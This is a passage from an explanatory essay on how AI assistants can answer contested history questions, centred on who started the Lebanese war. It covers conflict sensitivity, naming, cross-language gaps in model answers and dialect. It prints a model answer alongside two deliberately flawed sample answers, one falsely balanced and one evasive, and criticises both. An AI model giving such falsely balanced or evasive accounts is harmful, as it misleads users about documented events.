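Aid workers faced a version of this problem decades earlier. In *Do No Harm* (1999), the economist Mary Anderson described how well-meant aid had worsened conflicts, for example when armed groups stole supplies or when one community received visibly more than another. She told agencies to list what sets groups in a place against each other (dividers) and what still links them, such as a shared market or water system (connectors), and then to check how a project would affect each. This became the basis of conflict sensitivity, the aid sector's rule of checking whether an action deepens or eases divisions between groups. Kryshtal reports that the UN, the OECD and more than 35 humanitarian organisations have adopted it as an operating standard.

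In an answer about the Lebanese war, dividers include the massacre dates each community remembers and the habit of blaming a whole sect for a militia. One connector is the campaign by relatives of the missing from different communities, who together pressed for the 2018 law on their right to know. An assistant explaining the law can reasonably mention the campaign, because it is true and relevant. Adding it to every answer to soften the user's feelings would be covert persuasion, which operators should avoid.

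Anderson also warned about the messages that agencies send through their conduct. An evacuation plan that covers foreign staff but leaves local staff behind shows everyone whose lives the agency values more. An assistant can send a similar message by describing one side's victims by name, age and family while reporting only the number of victims on the other side.

The comparison is limited because an assistant cannot substitute other facts the way an agency can use a different road or distribute something else when it finds its food deliveries are causing trouble. Conflict sensitivity can guide the order, the wording and the choice of relevant detail, but it cannot justify leaving out who fired on the bus.

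### Two attempts at a shared textbook

Israeli and Palestinian teachers began testing the side-by-side form in the early 2000s. The Israeli psychologist Dan Bar-On and the Palestinian education researcher Sami Adwan brought them together to write a history textbook through their organisation, the Peace Research Institute in the Middle East. They chose two parallel narratives because they did not think one agreed narrative was possible while the conflict continued. Each page has the Israeli account on one side and the Palestinian account on the other, with blank space between for pupils to write in.

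Teachers reported that some pupils dismissed the other side's account as propaganda while treating their own as fact. Neither the Israeli nor the Palestinian education ministry adopted the book. In 2010 Israel's ministry summoned the head of a school near Gaza that had been using it, and Palestinian officials denied a press report that they had approved it for their schools.

The project still shows that, after long discussion, people on both sides can write accounts the other side can bear to read. But the pupils had a teacher to deal with their first reaction and weeks to get past it, while someone who asks an assistant may read two columns once, feel confirmed by one and leave. The format also gives little help when the columns contradict each other on a fact, because it leaves the pupil to decide which is right. And two national columns leave little space for people who fit neither, a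 problem that would be worse in Lebanon.

Lebanon tried to produce a single account instead. The Taif Agreement of 1989, which laid the basis for ending the war, called for a unified history textbook. A committee agreed on a curriculum, which the government issued in 2000, but the next year the education minister stopped a book for young children. It had listed the Arab conquest among the foreign conquests Lebanon outlasted, which offended people who consider the country Arab. A second attempt collapsed in 2012, partly over whether pupils should learn the name "Cedar Revolution" for the protests that preceded Syria's withdrawal in 2005. Students from Christian parties protested in Beirut and clashed with police.

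In both disputes, politicians disagreed mainly about what to call events and which other events to put beside them. Everyone knew that Arab armies had come in the seventh century and that crowds had filled central Beirut in 2005. A textbook needs a ministry's approval and usually settles on one name. An assistant can say that some Lebanese call the protests the Cedar Revolution and that others reject the name, which avoids some of the obstacles that stopped the textbook.

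### One answer, local answers or restraint

The argument for giving everyone the same answer is accountability. Members of different communities can compare screenshots, so a company can't quietly tell each of them what they want to hear. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025) proposes choosing that answer by maximum equal approval. As many people as possible on each side should say the answer fairly includes their perspective, and the percentage who do should be the same on each side.

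Suppose an operator shows three drafts to Christian and Muslim readers. Draft A wins approval from 80% of Christians and 40% of Muslims, draft B from 60% of each, and draft C from 30% of each. The rule selects B. It protects the smaller community because it uses the percentage of each group that approves, regardless of the group's size. But it would also select a fourth draft that left out who fired on the bus and won approval from 70% of each group. Operators should therefore fix the established findings first and compare only drafts that contain them.

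Stanford Graduate School of Business describes research by Andrew Hall and two coauthors in which a small change to their instructions led many models to take a more neutral stance, which more users trusted. That is a good reason to test tone with readers, but approval can also mislead because people can trust a vague answer as readily as an accurate one.

The best objection to giving everyone one answer is that somebody has to write it, probably far from Lebanon, and if that person misunderstands the country, the same mistake reaches everyone. Anthropic worries in its constitution about a "homogenization of views" because Claude talks to so many people. Locally adapted answers could draw on Lebanese historians and use terms that people there recognise. They could also explain what a Maronite is to a reader in Brazil, who may not know, and omit the explanation for a reader in Beirut, who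 would find it odd.

But adapting answers to the audience can lead a model to give each community its own history. A workable limit is to vary the explanation but keep the findings, the range of attributed accounts and the standard of proof the same. Anthropic gives Claude a heuristic for this: an attempt to influence someone is suspect if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing it, or if the person would be upset to find out. A user in Beirut would hardly mind that Brazilians get a definition of "Maronite", but would have good reason to object if Claude told Christians and Shiites that different gunmen were responsible for the same attack.

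Advocates of restraint would have assistants say as little as possible, and their reasons are serious. Models make more mistakes about less documented events, and no Lebanese institution has asked a foreign company to explain the country's civil war. A wrong answer could also hurt people who still live beside their former enemies. The strongest reply is that silence leaves unchallenged the version of the war that users learned from their families. Restraint makes more sense as a limit on what an assistant claims. The assistant can briefly describe what happened and decline to rank the causes in its own voice.

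Operators can combine the three positions by using common findings and local explanations, and by giving few verdicts on causes. The hardest cases will arise when a local reviewer wants to soften a finding to keep the peace. The finding should stay, but the reviewer can help phrase it.

### Names, verbs and labels

Some place names signal little more than the speaker's allegiance. In Northern Ireland, nationalists generally call the second-largest city Derry, while unionists tend to use its official name, Londonderry. The BBC usually writes Londonderry first and allows Derry afterwards, while The Guardian prefers Derry. Neither name contains a claim about who did what, so an assistant can give both once and then use the one the user chose. It should be more cautious about adopting a name that implies a right to territory, such as "Judea and Samaria", the Israeli government's term for the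 West Bank. In that case, it can use "the West Bank" and explain the other term if the user brings it up.

An assistant can often name a war by its date or place. "The 1948 war" is clear both to people who call it the War of Independence and to people who call it the Nakba, although an assistant should explain both names if someone asks what the war meant. Calling Lebanon's war a "civil war" suggests that the Lebanese were mainly responsible, which many of them deny. "The war of 1975 to 1990, usually called the Lebanese civil war" identifies the war without taking a side on who was responsible. An assistant should not replace the usual name with a date or place when that name states an established finding. "The July 1995 events" is less accurate than "the Srebrenica genocide", even though it may sound more neutral.

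"Violence erupted" hides the people responsible, as does the passive verb in the Nabu Museum's leaflet. Fausey and Boroditsky (2010), in *Subtle linguistic cues influence perceived blame and financial liability*, found that readers blamed a person more for an accidental fire, and wanted her to pay more, when the account said she caused it than when it said the fire simply happened. Such wording is harmless when the killer doesn't matter or the previous sentence has named him. It becomes a bias when an assistant writes "Palestinian fighters killed residents of Damour" but "people died at Tel al-Zaatar". A reviewer can check for this by listing every killing in an answer and marking whether the sentence names who did it. If nobody knows who did it, the assistant should say so.

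Labels for groups should be as specific as the evidence allows. The attackers of the bus should be called "Phalangist gunmen", not "Christians", and the fighters who clashed with the army "Palestinian armed groups", not "the Palestinians". Wartime labels often imply a judgment. The Lebanese left called its Christian opponents "isolationists", and parties on all sides call their own dead "martyrs". An assistant can quote such words and name the speaker, and say "killed" in its own voice for the dead on every side. "Terrorist" and "resistance fighter" also need a named speaker when the dispute is over whether the cause was legitimate, but the phrase "attack on civilians" needs no attribution when it describes what happened.

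### Three answers to the Lebanese question

Here is an answer to "Who started the war in Lebanon?" that follows these rules:

> The evidence does not show that one group alone started the war. Many people date it from 13 April 1975, when two attacks took place in Ain el-Rummaneh, a mainly Christian district of Beirut. First, gunmen whom nobody has reliably identified killed at least one person near a church where Pierre Gemayel, leader of the Phalangist party, attended a ceremony that day. Later, Phalangist gunmen fired on a bus carrying Palestinians and killed between 20 and 27 people, depending on the source. A survivor says some passengers had guns. Nobody has proved that a party leader ordered the shooting. The tensions were older than these attacks. The Cairo Agreement of 1969 allowed Palestinian armed groups to operate from Lebanon, and they clashed with the army in 1973. By convention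 the president was a Maronite Christian, and Christians had six seats in parliament for every five that Muslims had. People also went on strike and protested over living conditions in the early 1970s. Lebanese people disagree about which causes mattered most. Some accounts, often associated with Maronites, blame the Palestinian groups and their Lebanese allies for weakening the state. Others, often associated with Muslims or the left, start with the political system or inequality. A third view, the "war of others", mainly blames foreign powers. The political scientist Rex Brynen thinks Lebanon's internal problems were the main cause, but that the Palestinian presence and regional politics also mattered. If you meant the war between Israel and Hezbollah that began in October 2023, I can explain that one instead.

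| Words in the answer | Reason for the choice |
|---|---|
| "does not show that one group alone" | Answers the question first, without excusing anyone for a particular attack |
| "gunmen whom nobody has reliably identified" | Calling them Palestinian would present a suspicion as a fact |
| "Phalangist gunmen fired" | Names the party with an active verb, and does not blame Christians in general |
| "between 20 and 27 people, depending on the source" | Reports a real difference between published counts |
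| "six seats in parliament for every five" | Gives a fact that users can check, where "unfair system" would give a judgement |
| "often associated with" | Avoids telling a Maronite or Muslim user what they believe |
| "The political scientist Rex Brynen" | Gives one scholar's weighing of the causes as his own and not as a consensus |
| "If you meant the war" | Deals with the other reading without making the user answer a question first |

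The answer leaves out Black Saturday and Damour because they happened after the war began. If the user then asks about one of them, the assistant should answer and can briefly mention the other as part of the same months of killing. A person whose relative died on the bus may still resent the sentence about guns, and someone certain that Palestinians attacked the church may consider "nobody has reliably identified" a cover-up. Both sentences reflect the evidence, so they should stay, but before launch an operator should find out how people from several communities read them.

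A falsely balanced answer is shorter and may look fairer:

> Christians say the Palestinians started the war by attacking a church on 13 April 1975. Muslims say the Christians started it by attacking a bus the same day. Both communities suffered greatly, and both views are equally valid.

This answer presents two documented attacks as only what communities "say" happened. It repeats the claim that the church gunmen were Palestinian without adding that nobody has identified them, and it attributes what Phalangist gunmen did to Christians as a whole. It also leaves out Lebanese people who blame the political system, foreign powers or leaders from their own community. "Equally valid" is the wrong standard for claims about who fired, because those claims are either true or false.

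An evasive answer can be entirely true:

> The Lebanese civil war was complex and painful. Tensions had been building for years, and violence broke out in April 1975 after a series of tragic incidents. Many people died on all sides. Because the subject remains sensitive, it is important to consult a variety of sources. Would you like to learn about Lebanon's reconstruction after the war?

This answer leaves out who did what. Violence "erupted", lives "were lost", and the "incidents" are mentioned without a place, victims or gunmen. The answer recommends consulting other sources but names none, and it ends with an offer to discuss something else. A grader looking for slant would find no fault with it, so a test also has to check for the facts a good answer should contain, starting with who fired on the bus.

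## Keeping the facts the same across languages

A Lebanese user can ask about the war in Arabic, French or English, and many people switch between these languages. If the Arabic answer says that Phalangist gunmen fired on the bus and the French one says only that violence broke out, the assistant has a cross-language gap, a difference between its answers to the same question in two languages. Hebrew and Arabic speakers, or Turkish and Kurdish speakers, are largely on opposite sides of a conflict, so a gap between their languages gives each side a different history, even if nobody intended it. Lebanon's communities share Arabic, so a gap there would probably divide people by schooling, or residents from the diaspora, more than it would divide sects.

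### Different death tolls for the same attack

In *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025) picked 50 Israeli airstrikes against Palestinians and 50 Turkish airstrikes against Kurds from a conflict database. They gave GPT-3.5 the date and place of each attack and asked how many people had died, repeating every question 50 times in each side's language. The estimates were 34 ± 11% lower in Hebrew than in Arabic, and 33 ± 12% lower in Turkish than in Kurdish. In the attacker's language, the model was also more likely to deny that the attack had happened or to describe a different one. Counting those answers as zero deaths would widen the average gap to more than 50%.

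When asked what had happened in the Israeli attacks, the model also mentioned dead children six times as often in Arabic as in Hebrew, and used the word "terrorist" more than six times as often in Hebrew as in Arabic.

The model gave higher death tolls in Arabic than in Hebrew, but its figures were too high in both languages. Averaging the two answers would therefore also have produced a wrong number. Steinert and Kazenwadel looked up Arabic news reports of the attacks, and the death tolls there matched the database.

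GPT-3.5 is long obsolete. A smaller test of GPT-4, with ten airstrikes from each conflict, showed the same pattern, but nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with the models of 2026. Ram's *The Bias in the Machine* compared three chatbots' accounts of the Israel–Gaza conflict in Hebrew, Arabic and English, and included Arabic prompts from Lebanon. The chatbots differed in the facts they presented, whom they held responsible and which sources they used. They relied heavily on official state institutions, even when these circulated contested or misleading claims.

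### Different sides of the same dispute

The largest recent test concerns the war in Ukraine. In September 2026 Chupilkin gave GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash twenty statements in 112 languages and collected 67,200 agreement scores. Ten statements were pro-Russian, for example that NATO's expansion bears substantial responsibility for the war, and each had a pro-Ukrainian counterpart. A language's balance is the models' average agreement with the pro-Russian statements minus that with the pro-Ukrainian ones. It can range from −100 (entirely pro-Ukrainian) to 100 (entirely pro-Russian).

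The models leaned towards Ukraine in every language, but by very different amounts. On a scale where more negative scores are more pro-Ukrainian, they scored −70.49 in Ukrainian, −53.87 in Swedish, −44.97 in Russian and −42.72 in Mandarin. The weakest leaning, −27.31, was in Sango, a national language of the Central African Republic. Countries whose official languages produced more pro-Ukrainian answers had tended to give Ukraine more government aid relative to the size of their economies (r = −0.707).

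The Sango result may reflect poor comprehension more than politics. A model that understood none of the statements and gave each a middling score would have a balance of 0, so poor comprehension moves a score towards zero. Since the scores in every language favoured Ukraine, that movement looks like a shift towards Russia. Suppose a model would have a balance of −48, about the average for all countries, if it understood every statement. If it understood only 57% of the Sango statements and rated the rest neutrally, its balance would be about −27, which is almost exactly what Chupilkin found.

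The country scores suggest the same thing. The Central African Republic had the most Russia-leaning score, −38.25, and Chupilkin cites a report by UN experts that Russian private military and security personnel were supporting the country's armed forces. If that score is the average of its two official languages, French and Sango, French must have scored about −49. That is close to the world average, so the whole deviation would come from Sango. Software generated and checked the translations, so errors in small languages are another possible explanation. Adding statements nobody disputes, such as "Kyiv is the capital of Ukraine", would show how well the models understood each language.

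The 25-point gap between Ukrainian and Russian is the more reliable finding, though, because models handle both languages well, so comprehension can't explain it. Most of the statements were judgements about motives, justice or a fair peace, so the test shows that the models' opinions shift with language, not that they give different dates or death tolls.

In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on seven disputes between countries with different languages. In 36.7% of cases, a model's stance reversed when the language changed. For example, GPT-4o-mini sided with Greece over the Aegean islands when asked in Greek and with Turkey when asked in Turkish. But no model changed its stance that Palestinians are oppressed, whatever the language or wording of the question.

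Part of this gap may come from the translations. In one of the printed examples, the Ukrainian prompt asks which side is justified in the war, but the Russian one asks roughly which side "came forward" in it. Different answers to those two prompts don't necessarily mean that the model's position varies by language. Anyone comparing answers across languages should first have fluent speakers check the prompts.

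The form of the question also affects whether a model takes a side. Kim and Kim (2025), in *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs*, asked five older models about four disputes between Korea, China and Japan. Bllossom, a small Korean model, took no clear side in 12 of its 16 answers to open questions, but took a side all 16 times when it had to choose between two countries. Forced choices therefore probably exaggerate the gap users would see in ordinary answers.

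Kim and Kim also report that answers to factual questions mostly followed the language of the question. This is weaker evidence of factual inconsistency than it seems, because the questions were about "your country", such as its name or dialling code. Answering "Japan" in Japanese and "China" in Chinese reflects an assumption about where the user lives, not a factual error.

*This Land is {Your, My} Land* (2023) introduced BorderLines, a much larger set of questions about 251 disputed territories in 49 languages. The dataset records who controls 161 of the territories, which helps to separate control from entitlement, two questions that people easily confuse. Who controls a territory is usually a matter of fact, and the answer should be the same in every language, but a model may need to attribute differing accounts of who is entitled to it.

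How much models' answers differ between languages can vary from question to question, even within one subject. In *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History*, Cocu, Cristia and Dumitran (2025) put 14 statements to 13 models in Romanian, Hungarian, English and Russian. Answers in the four languages matched almost perfectly on whether Ion Antonescu's wartime regime was responsible for crimes in the Holocaust in Romania. They differed on whether Transylvania was predominantly Romanian in 1918, when it passed from Hungary to Romania. The Hungarian answers scored only 0.38 out of 1 for agreement with the overall consensus.

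That second statement mixes a fact with a judgement. Hungary's own 1910 census recorded a little over half of the region's people as Romanian speakers, and people can reasonably disagree about whether this makes the region "predominantly" Romanian. An assistant could give the census figure in all four languages and leave out "predominantly".

In the same study, even within a single language, the models gave the same yes-or-no answer in all four runs only 75% to 81% of the time. A difference between one Romanian answer and one Hungarian answer may therefore be chance, and only repeating the question can show a gap between the languages.

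### True answers that leave different things out

Two accurate answers can still give users different histories. In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models in twelve languages about 21 disputed inventions and discoveries, and analysed 75,896 answers. Many of the questions, such as "Who invented the radio?", had the same form as the Lebanese one.

In Russian, 85% of the answers about radio named Alexander Popov, compared with 48% in the other languages. Brazil's Alberto Santos-Dumont appeared in 81% of the Portuguese answers about the aeroplane and 66% of those in other languages. The Wright brothers appeared in at least 98% of the answers in every language. So the famous English-speaking claimants were named consistently across languages, while the others were named more often in answers in their own language.

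Only 4.6% of answers presented one inventor as settled fact and left out every rival, so most users learned that there was a dispute. But the share was 23.6% for insulin, where the Canadian Frederick Banting overshadows the Romanian Nicolae Paulescu. Similarly, English answers about Lebanon might always mention the Palestinian groups and the Phalangists, which foreign correspondents wrote about constantly, but leave out the strikes that left-wing Lebanese scholars emphasise.

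Some of the historical judgements that models make hardly change with the language of the prompt. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) had models score how the power of the state and of society rose and fell over countries' histories. For five countries, it compared English prompts with prompts in the local language. The timing and direction of the changes matched closely, with correlations between 0.86 and 0.99. The models often reasoned in English even when the prompt was in another language, which may help explain the match. Accounts of broad national trends are also less likely to differ between language communities than accounts of who fired first in a conflict.

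### Why the answers differ

A model learns from all its languages together, but the words in a question affect which parts of that learning shape the answer. Turkish words appear mostly beside other Turkish words in training, so a question in Turkish makes the claims and phrases of Turkish writers more likely. It also makes the model more likely to leave out what those writers leave out. For example, Steinert and Kazenwadel searched Turkish news for the 50 Turkish airstrikes and found a death toll for only one.

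When a model has seen little about an event, it may substitute a more famous one. When asked in Turkish about airstrikes on Kurdish targets, GPT-3.5 often replied that 13 Turkish soldiers had died in a cave. This was a garbled account of the Kurdish armed group PKK's killing of 13 Turkish captives in 2021. The words "Turkish", "killed" and "PKK" presumably occurred together far more often in reports of those deaths than in reports of any single airstrike. Similarly, a model asked about a killing in a small Lebanese village could give the death toll from Damour. These mistakes differ between languages because different events are famous in each.

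The amount of text about a person or event isn't the whole explanation. When Guey and colleagues adjusted for it, using the length of each inventor's Wikipedia article in each language as a rough measure, the advantage of asking in the inventor's own language barely shrank. They suggest that the cause may be how prominently people appear across a language's writing and how they are portrayed there.

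The developer matters as well. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* points out that a company's home region affects its training data, the languages it supports and its moderation rules, and that these influences are hard to separate. In the East Asian test, Bllossom mostly took Korea's side even when the question was in Chinese or English. An operator whose model behaves like this may see answers that are very consistent across languages but strongly slanted.

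Searching for sources can also make a model state different facts in different languages. Östling and Kurfalı (2026), in *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, hid two contradictory sentences, each in a different language, in collections of news articles. One sentence might name John Delcroft as a band's original singer, and the other John Ashwren. The researchers then asked twelve models for the singer's name, and swapped the languages of the two sentences to see whether the answer changed.

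The models almost never mentioned the contradiction. When given about 1,000 words of text, GPT-5.2 gave a single name in all 2,400 trials, and with 25,000 words it gave both names in only 13. Language determined which name a model chose in less than 10% of cases. In those cases, several models clearly preferred the sentence in the language of the question, and nearly all disfavored Russian.

Östling and Kurfalı told the models to answer with only a name, which discouraged them from explaining. When they removed that instruction, the models still didn't mention most contradictions. They also kept the models' reasoning to a minimum. They cite other research in which the best models found about 60% of planted contradictions when told to look for them. A model that reasons for longer might do better, but an operator shouldn't assume that it will notice a conflict between sources unprompted.

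### State media in the training data

Governments can affect a model's answers without controlling the company that makes it. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced this process in China through several linked studies.

Waight and colleagues began with CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models. About 3.1 million of its Chinese documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with news that the Chinese state had scripted or promoted. That was about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders or institutions, the share reached almost 24%. Companies keep their training data secret, so the researchers gave commercial models the first half of distinctive phrases from state media. The models completed between 3% and 10% of them word for word, which suggests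 that the phrases were in their training data.

To test whether such text changes answers, the researchers then trained Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on additional Chinese documents. After training on only 6,400 articles scripted by the state, almost 80% of the model's answers in Chinese about China's government were more favourable than the original model's. After 64,000 articles, its description of China changed from an autocracy to a democracy. Other Chinese news and ordinary web pages also made the answers more favourable, but by less. The effect spread most strongly to languages with similar writing, such as Japanese.

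Commercial models showed the expected pattern. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers about Chinese politics without knowing which language each question had been asked in. They judged the answer to the question asked in Chinese more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time. For other subjects, they chose the answer to the question asked in Chinese about half the time. Across 37 countries whose language is spoken mainly in that country, the models' answers in the local language were also more favourable to the government where the press was less free.

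The published experiments used models that are now out of date, but the researchers have repeated the work. Their Good Authority article, *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, reports the same international pattern for GPT-5.5.

Together, the studies are strong evidence that state media caused the slant in commercial models, but no single study proves it. Extra training on a text at the end affects a model more than the same text would in the original mix, and a country with a controlled press may differ from others in many other ways.

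Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have most influence when it publishes a lot, repeats the same phrases, and writes in a language that has little other text and is used mainly in one country. Lebanon meets few of these conditions because its parties compete with one another and share Arabic with more than 20 countries. A party might still dominate a narrow subject, such as a battle that only its newspaper described at length.

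Blocking party websites would not solve this. Only 12% of the matching Chinese documents came from a known government or news site, because the text had been copied across the web. An operator that bars a party's channel from its search results could still retrieve the channel's version of events from a blog.

### What should stay the same

A useful test is to imagine two relatives, one in Beirut and one in Paris, reading each other the answers a model gave them. Both answers should include the same events, figures and people responsible, even if one explains more. The table applies this test to the Lebanese question.

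| Part of the answer | Same in every language | Free to vary |
|---|---|---|
| The bus attack | Phalangist gunmen fired on the bus | "Kataeb" or "Phalangists", and how much the answer explains about the party |
| The death toll | Between 20 and 27, depending on the source | The way of writing numbers |
| The church shooting | Nobody has reliably identified the gunmen | How the answer describes the district to someone who doesn't know it |
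| The causes | The same attributed accounts, with the same evidence for each | Examples that the reader is likely to recognise |
| The name of the war | No name that blames one side, unless the answer attributes it | "The events", if the user calls it that |
| Sources | The same evidence behind each claim | A translation or a book in the reader's language |

Uncertainty about the facts should also be the same in every language. An English answer that nobody has reliably identified the gunmen contradicts an Arabic answer that they were Palestinian, even if every date and number matches.

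Translation can undo this work in small ways. Arabic news reports often use *ustushhida*, "was martyred", where an English report would say "was killed", so a fluent translation into Arabic may praise one side's dead. The usual Arabic passive, *qutilu*, "they were killed", also tends to leave out who killed them. A translator should keep the active verb and the name of the party responsible. The two answers don't have to match sentence by sentence, and forcing them to would probably make one read badly.

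### Remedies and the evidence for them

Waight and colleagues note that companies could remove the visible difference between languages by translating every question into English, answering it there and translating the answer back, but that the underlying influence on the training data would remain. This would also spread the gaps in English writing to users of every language, so answers could be consistent and still wrong. In the inventions study, users who asked in English were the least likely to hear about several of the lesser-known claimants.

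Searching in several languages finds evidence that searching in one would miss. For a question about Ain el-Rummaneh, the service would search in Arabic, French and English and reserve space for documents from each, so that documents in the user's language didn't crowd out the rest. *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) adds Wikipedia passages in several languages to the BorderLines questions and labels the viewpoint of each passage, so developers can test whether a search returns only one country's case.

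A model can find the documents and still ignore the disagreement between them, as GPT-5.2 did with the two singers. The service should therefore first list what each document claims, with its date and source, then compare the lists, and only then write the answer. *Improving Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Language Models through Dialectic Reasoning Argumentations* (2025) tested a related method, in which the model reasons through the competing arguments. But its trial on territorial disputes used the older GPT-4o and only 60 prompts, too few to support a firm conclusion.

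There is also little reporting to retrieve on some events. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) notes that GDELT, a large news database, mostly lacks local reporting in languages such as Hausa, Tigrinya and Burmese. A search of GDELT can therefore return English reports and miss what people in the area wrote.

A shared fact sheet is the most direct remedy. Historians and reviewers who read the relevant languages would write down the established findings, the ranges and the attributed accounts for the questions people ask most. The assistant would receive the same sheet whatever language the user wrote in. An entry on the bus attack might read:

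Phalangist gunmen fired on a bus carrying Palestinians on 13 April 1975. The shooting killed 20 to 27 people, depending on the source. A survivor says some passengers had guns. Nobody has proved that a party leader ordered the shooting. A model should not call the gunmen "the Christians".

Each entry would also include the original passages it is based on, the date it was last checked and approved translations of the sensitive words. The sheet would address the main cause of the wrong airstrike figures, because the model would no longer have to rely on memory to match a little-known attack to a number.

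The evidence for fact sheets is indirect but encouraging. When Guey and colleagues named two claimants in the question, the share of answers that left out every rival fell from 11.2% to 3.1%. The named claimants appeared in 84% to 91% of the answers. Information in the prompt therefore seems to have a good chance of reaching the user, but 84% would be too low for a fact as basic as who fired on the bus, so a second check should confirm that the finished answer includes each essential item.

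A fact sheet can't cover every village, and a mistake in it will reach users in all languages. A sheet based only on English sources will have much the same weakness as answering through English. The operator should build each entry from sources in every relevant language and let readers report errors. It shouldn't settle a disagreement by counting how many languages each side's claim appears in, since translations of one report are still one source.

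Telling users that sources differ is the easiest remedy, and it is honest when they do. But a general notice such as "accounts of this event vary by language" gives people no way to judge the accounts, and it could cast doubt on well-established facts such as the Srebrenica genocide. A specific sentence such as "Published counts of the dead range from 20 to 27" is better. Nobody seems to have tested whether either kind of notice changes what people in a divided society believe. Both kinds also depend on the other remedies, because a model can't report a disagreement it hasn't detected.

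For the Lebanese question, an operator should start with the fact sheet, since the question is predictable and the main facts fit on a page. The operator can use multilingual search for the many events the sheet leaves out, and point out disagreements where careful sources differ. If the search finds a reliable account in French and nothing in Arabic, the assistant should still give that account to the Arabic-speaking user and say where it comes from.

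## Answering in a low-resource dialect

An assistant with a fact sheet on the bus attack still has to understand a user who types *min ballash el-harb bi Lebnen?* ("Who started the war in Lebanon?"), which is spoken Lebanese Arabic in improvised spelling. It must then decide whether to reply in dialect or in the standard Arabic of newspapers. It is more likely to make mistakes in dialect, and fewer people are qualified to catch them.

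### What makes dialect harder

Authentic written Lebanese is scarce. *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Low-Resource Dialect Translation* (Yakhni and Chehab, 2025) compared training on about 140,000 Lebanese sentences with English versions, nearly all of them translations of film subtitles and travel phrases, with training on about 3,000 sentences from a Lebanese podcast. Before any extra training, the small open model Aya23-8B scored 68.7 out of 100 for translating authentic Lebanese into English. The podcast sentences raised the score to 73.6, while the translated sentences raised it only to 70.9. An operator with a small budget should therefore collect sentences that Lebanese people have actually said.

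The same untrained model scored 85.5 on news text translated into Lebanese. A developer who used only that test would overestimate how well the model understands real users. However, the authentic test had only 70 passages, drawn from conversational stories, so differences in subject and style may explain part of the gap.

Dialect also has no fixed spelling. For *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues*, Al Kautsar, Almheiri and colleagues (2026) had native speakers revise 3,471 dialogues a GPT model had drafted in standard Arabic, then translate each into the dialect of one of 13 countries, including Lebanon. The dialect versions had slightly fewer words in total but 40% more distinct ones, partly because people spell the same word in different ways. Many Lebanese also type in Latin letters and use digits for some sounds. A search in that spelling can miss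 every Arabic-script document on the subject unless the service first converts the query to Arabic script. Yakhni and Chehab used a converter and still had to correct its output by hand.

Standard Arabic also affects how people and models write dialect. *Versteasch du mi?* (2026) describes a strong pull towards standard German when either speakers or models write the German dialect of South Tyrol. Speakers borrow standard spelling conventions, and models are trained on far more standard German than dialect.

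Qualified reviewers are hard to find. Al Kautsar and colleagues employed two native speakers per country and spent about $10,000 in total. That may be enough to check dialogues about weddings, but reviewers of answers about the Lebanese war need to know its history as well as the dialect. Two reviewers can't represent all the communities that disagree about the war.

### When a language's name or script marks a community

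Bosnian, Croatian, Montenegrin and Serbian are so similar that their speakers can mostly understand one another. The international standard for language codes groups them under one "macro-language", as Ljubešić (2021) notes in *BERTić*. Software often confuses them. *OpenLID-v3* (2026) reports 114 errors among 402 sentences that a program had labelled Bosnian, and 13 among 402 that it had labelled Croatian. Most of the mislabelled sentences were Serbian.

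Calling a user's language by the wrong name can offend them. If a Bosniak in Sarajevo asks about the siege of the city and the assistant announces that it will answer in Serbian, the user may stop reading. Montenegro once avoided this problem by calling the language simply "mother tongue", according to *Boundary effects in a three-state modified voter model for languages* (2007). A new constitution later made Montenegrin official. An assistant can likewise reply without naming the language, or call it what the user calls it.

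Script can be just as sensitive. Serbian uses both Cyrillic and Latin letters, while Croatian uses Latin. In 2013 protesters smashed official Cyrillic signs in Vukovar, a Croatian town that Serb forces had besieged and destroyed in 1991. The safest default is for the model to reply in the user's script.

Most people in Lebanon who type Arabic in Latin letters are just chatting. But the poet Said Akl, who inspired a Christian militia called the Guardians of the Cedars, designed a Latin alphabet for Lebanese because he considered it a separate language from Arabic. An assistant should therefore avoid telling users whether Lebanese is its own language.

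Pronunciation matters for voice assistants. *Navigating Dialectal Bias and Ethical Complexities in Levantine Arabic Hate Speech Detection* (Haj Ahmed, Yew and colleagues, 2024) reports that in Syria, the way people said the letter *qaf* became a sign of loyalty to the government during the war. Lebanese speakers also pronounce it in several ways. An operator should ask people from different regions how a synthetic voice sounds to them, and should not use a user's accent to guess their sect.

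### What the tests found

The best models now understand dialect about as well as standard Arabic, at least on everyday subjects. In the 13-country test, GPT-5 chose the culturally appropriate reply 94.8% of the time in dialect and 94.3% in standard Arabic. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 93.9% and 94.2%. Smaller models still did worse in dialect. Gemma-2-9B, for example, scored 60.9% in dialect and 67.1% in standard Arabic. In *DialectalArabicMMLU* (2025), Altakrori, Habash and colleagues also found large differences between dialects when they tested 19 small open models.

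Writing in the right dialect is harder. When Al Kautsar and colleagues asked for a reply in a particular country's dialect, an automatic identifier recognised that dialect in 45% of GPT-5's replies and 51% of Gemini's. These figures are probably too low, because the identifier also failed to recognise about a quarter of the two models' standard Arabic, and many sentences are equally natural in neighbouring countries.

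Older models tended not to write in dialect. *AL-QASIDA* (Robinson, Abdelmoneim and colleagues, 2024) tested nine of them in eight Arabic dialects and found that they understood dialect better than they produced it. One researcher needed 14 turns to get ChatGPT to answer in Egyptian Arabic. Some models kept to the user's dialect better before post-training than after it, which suggests that post-training had biased them toward standard Arabic. Giving a model a few examples in the dialect helped.

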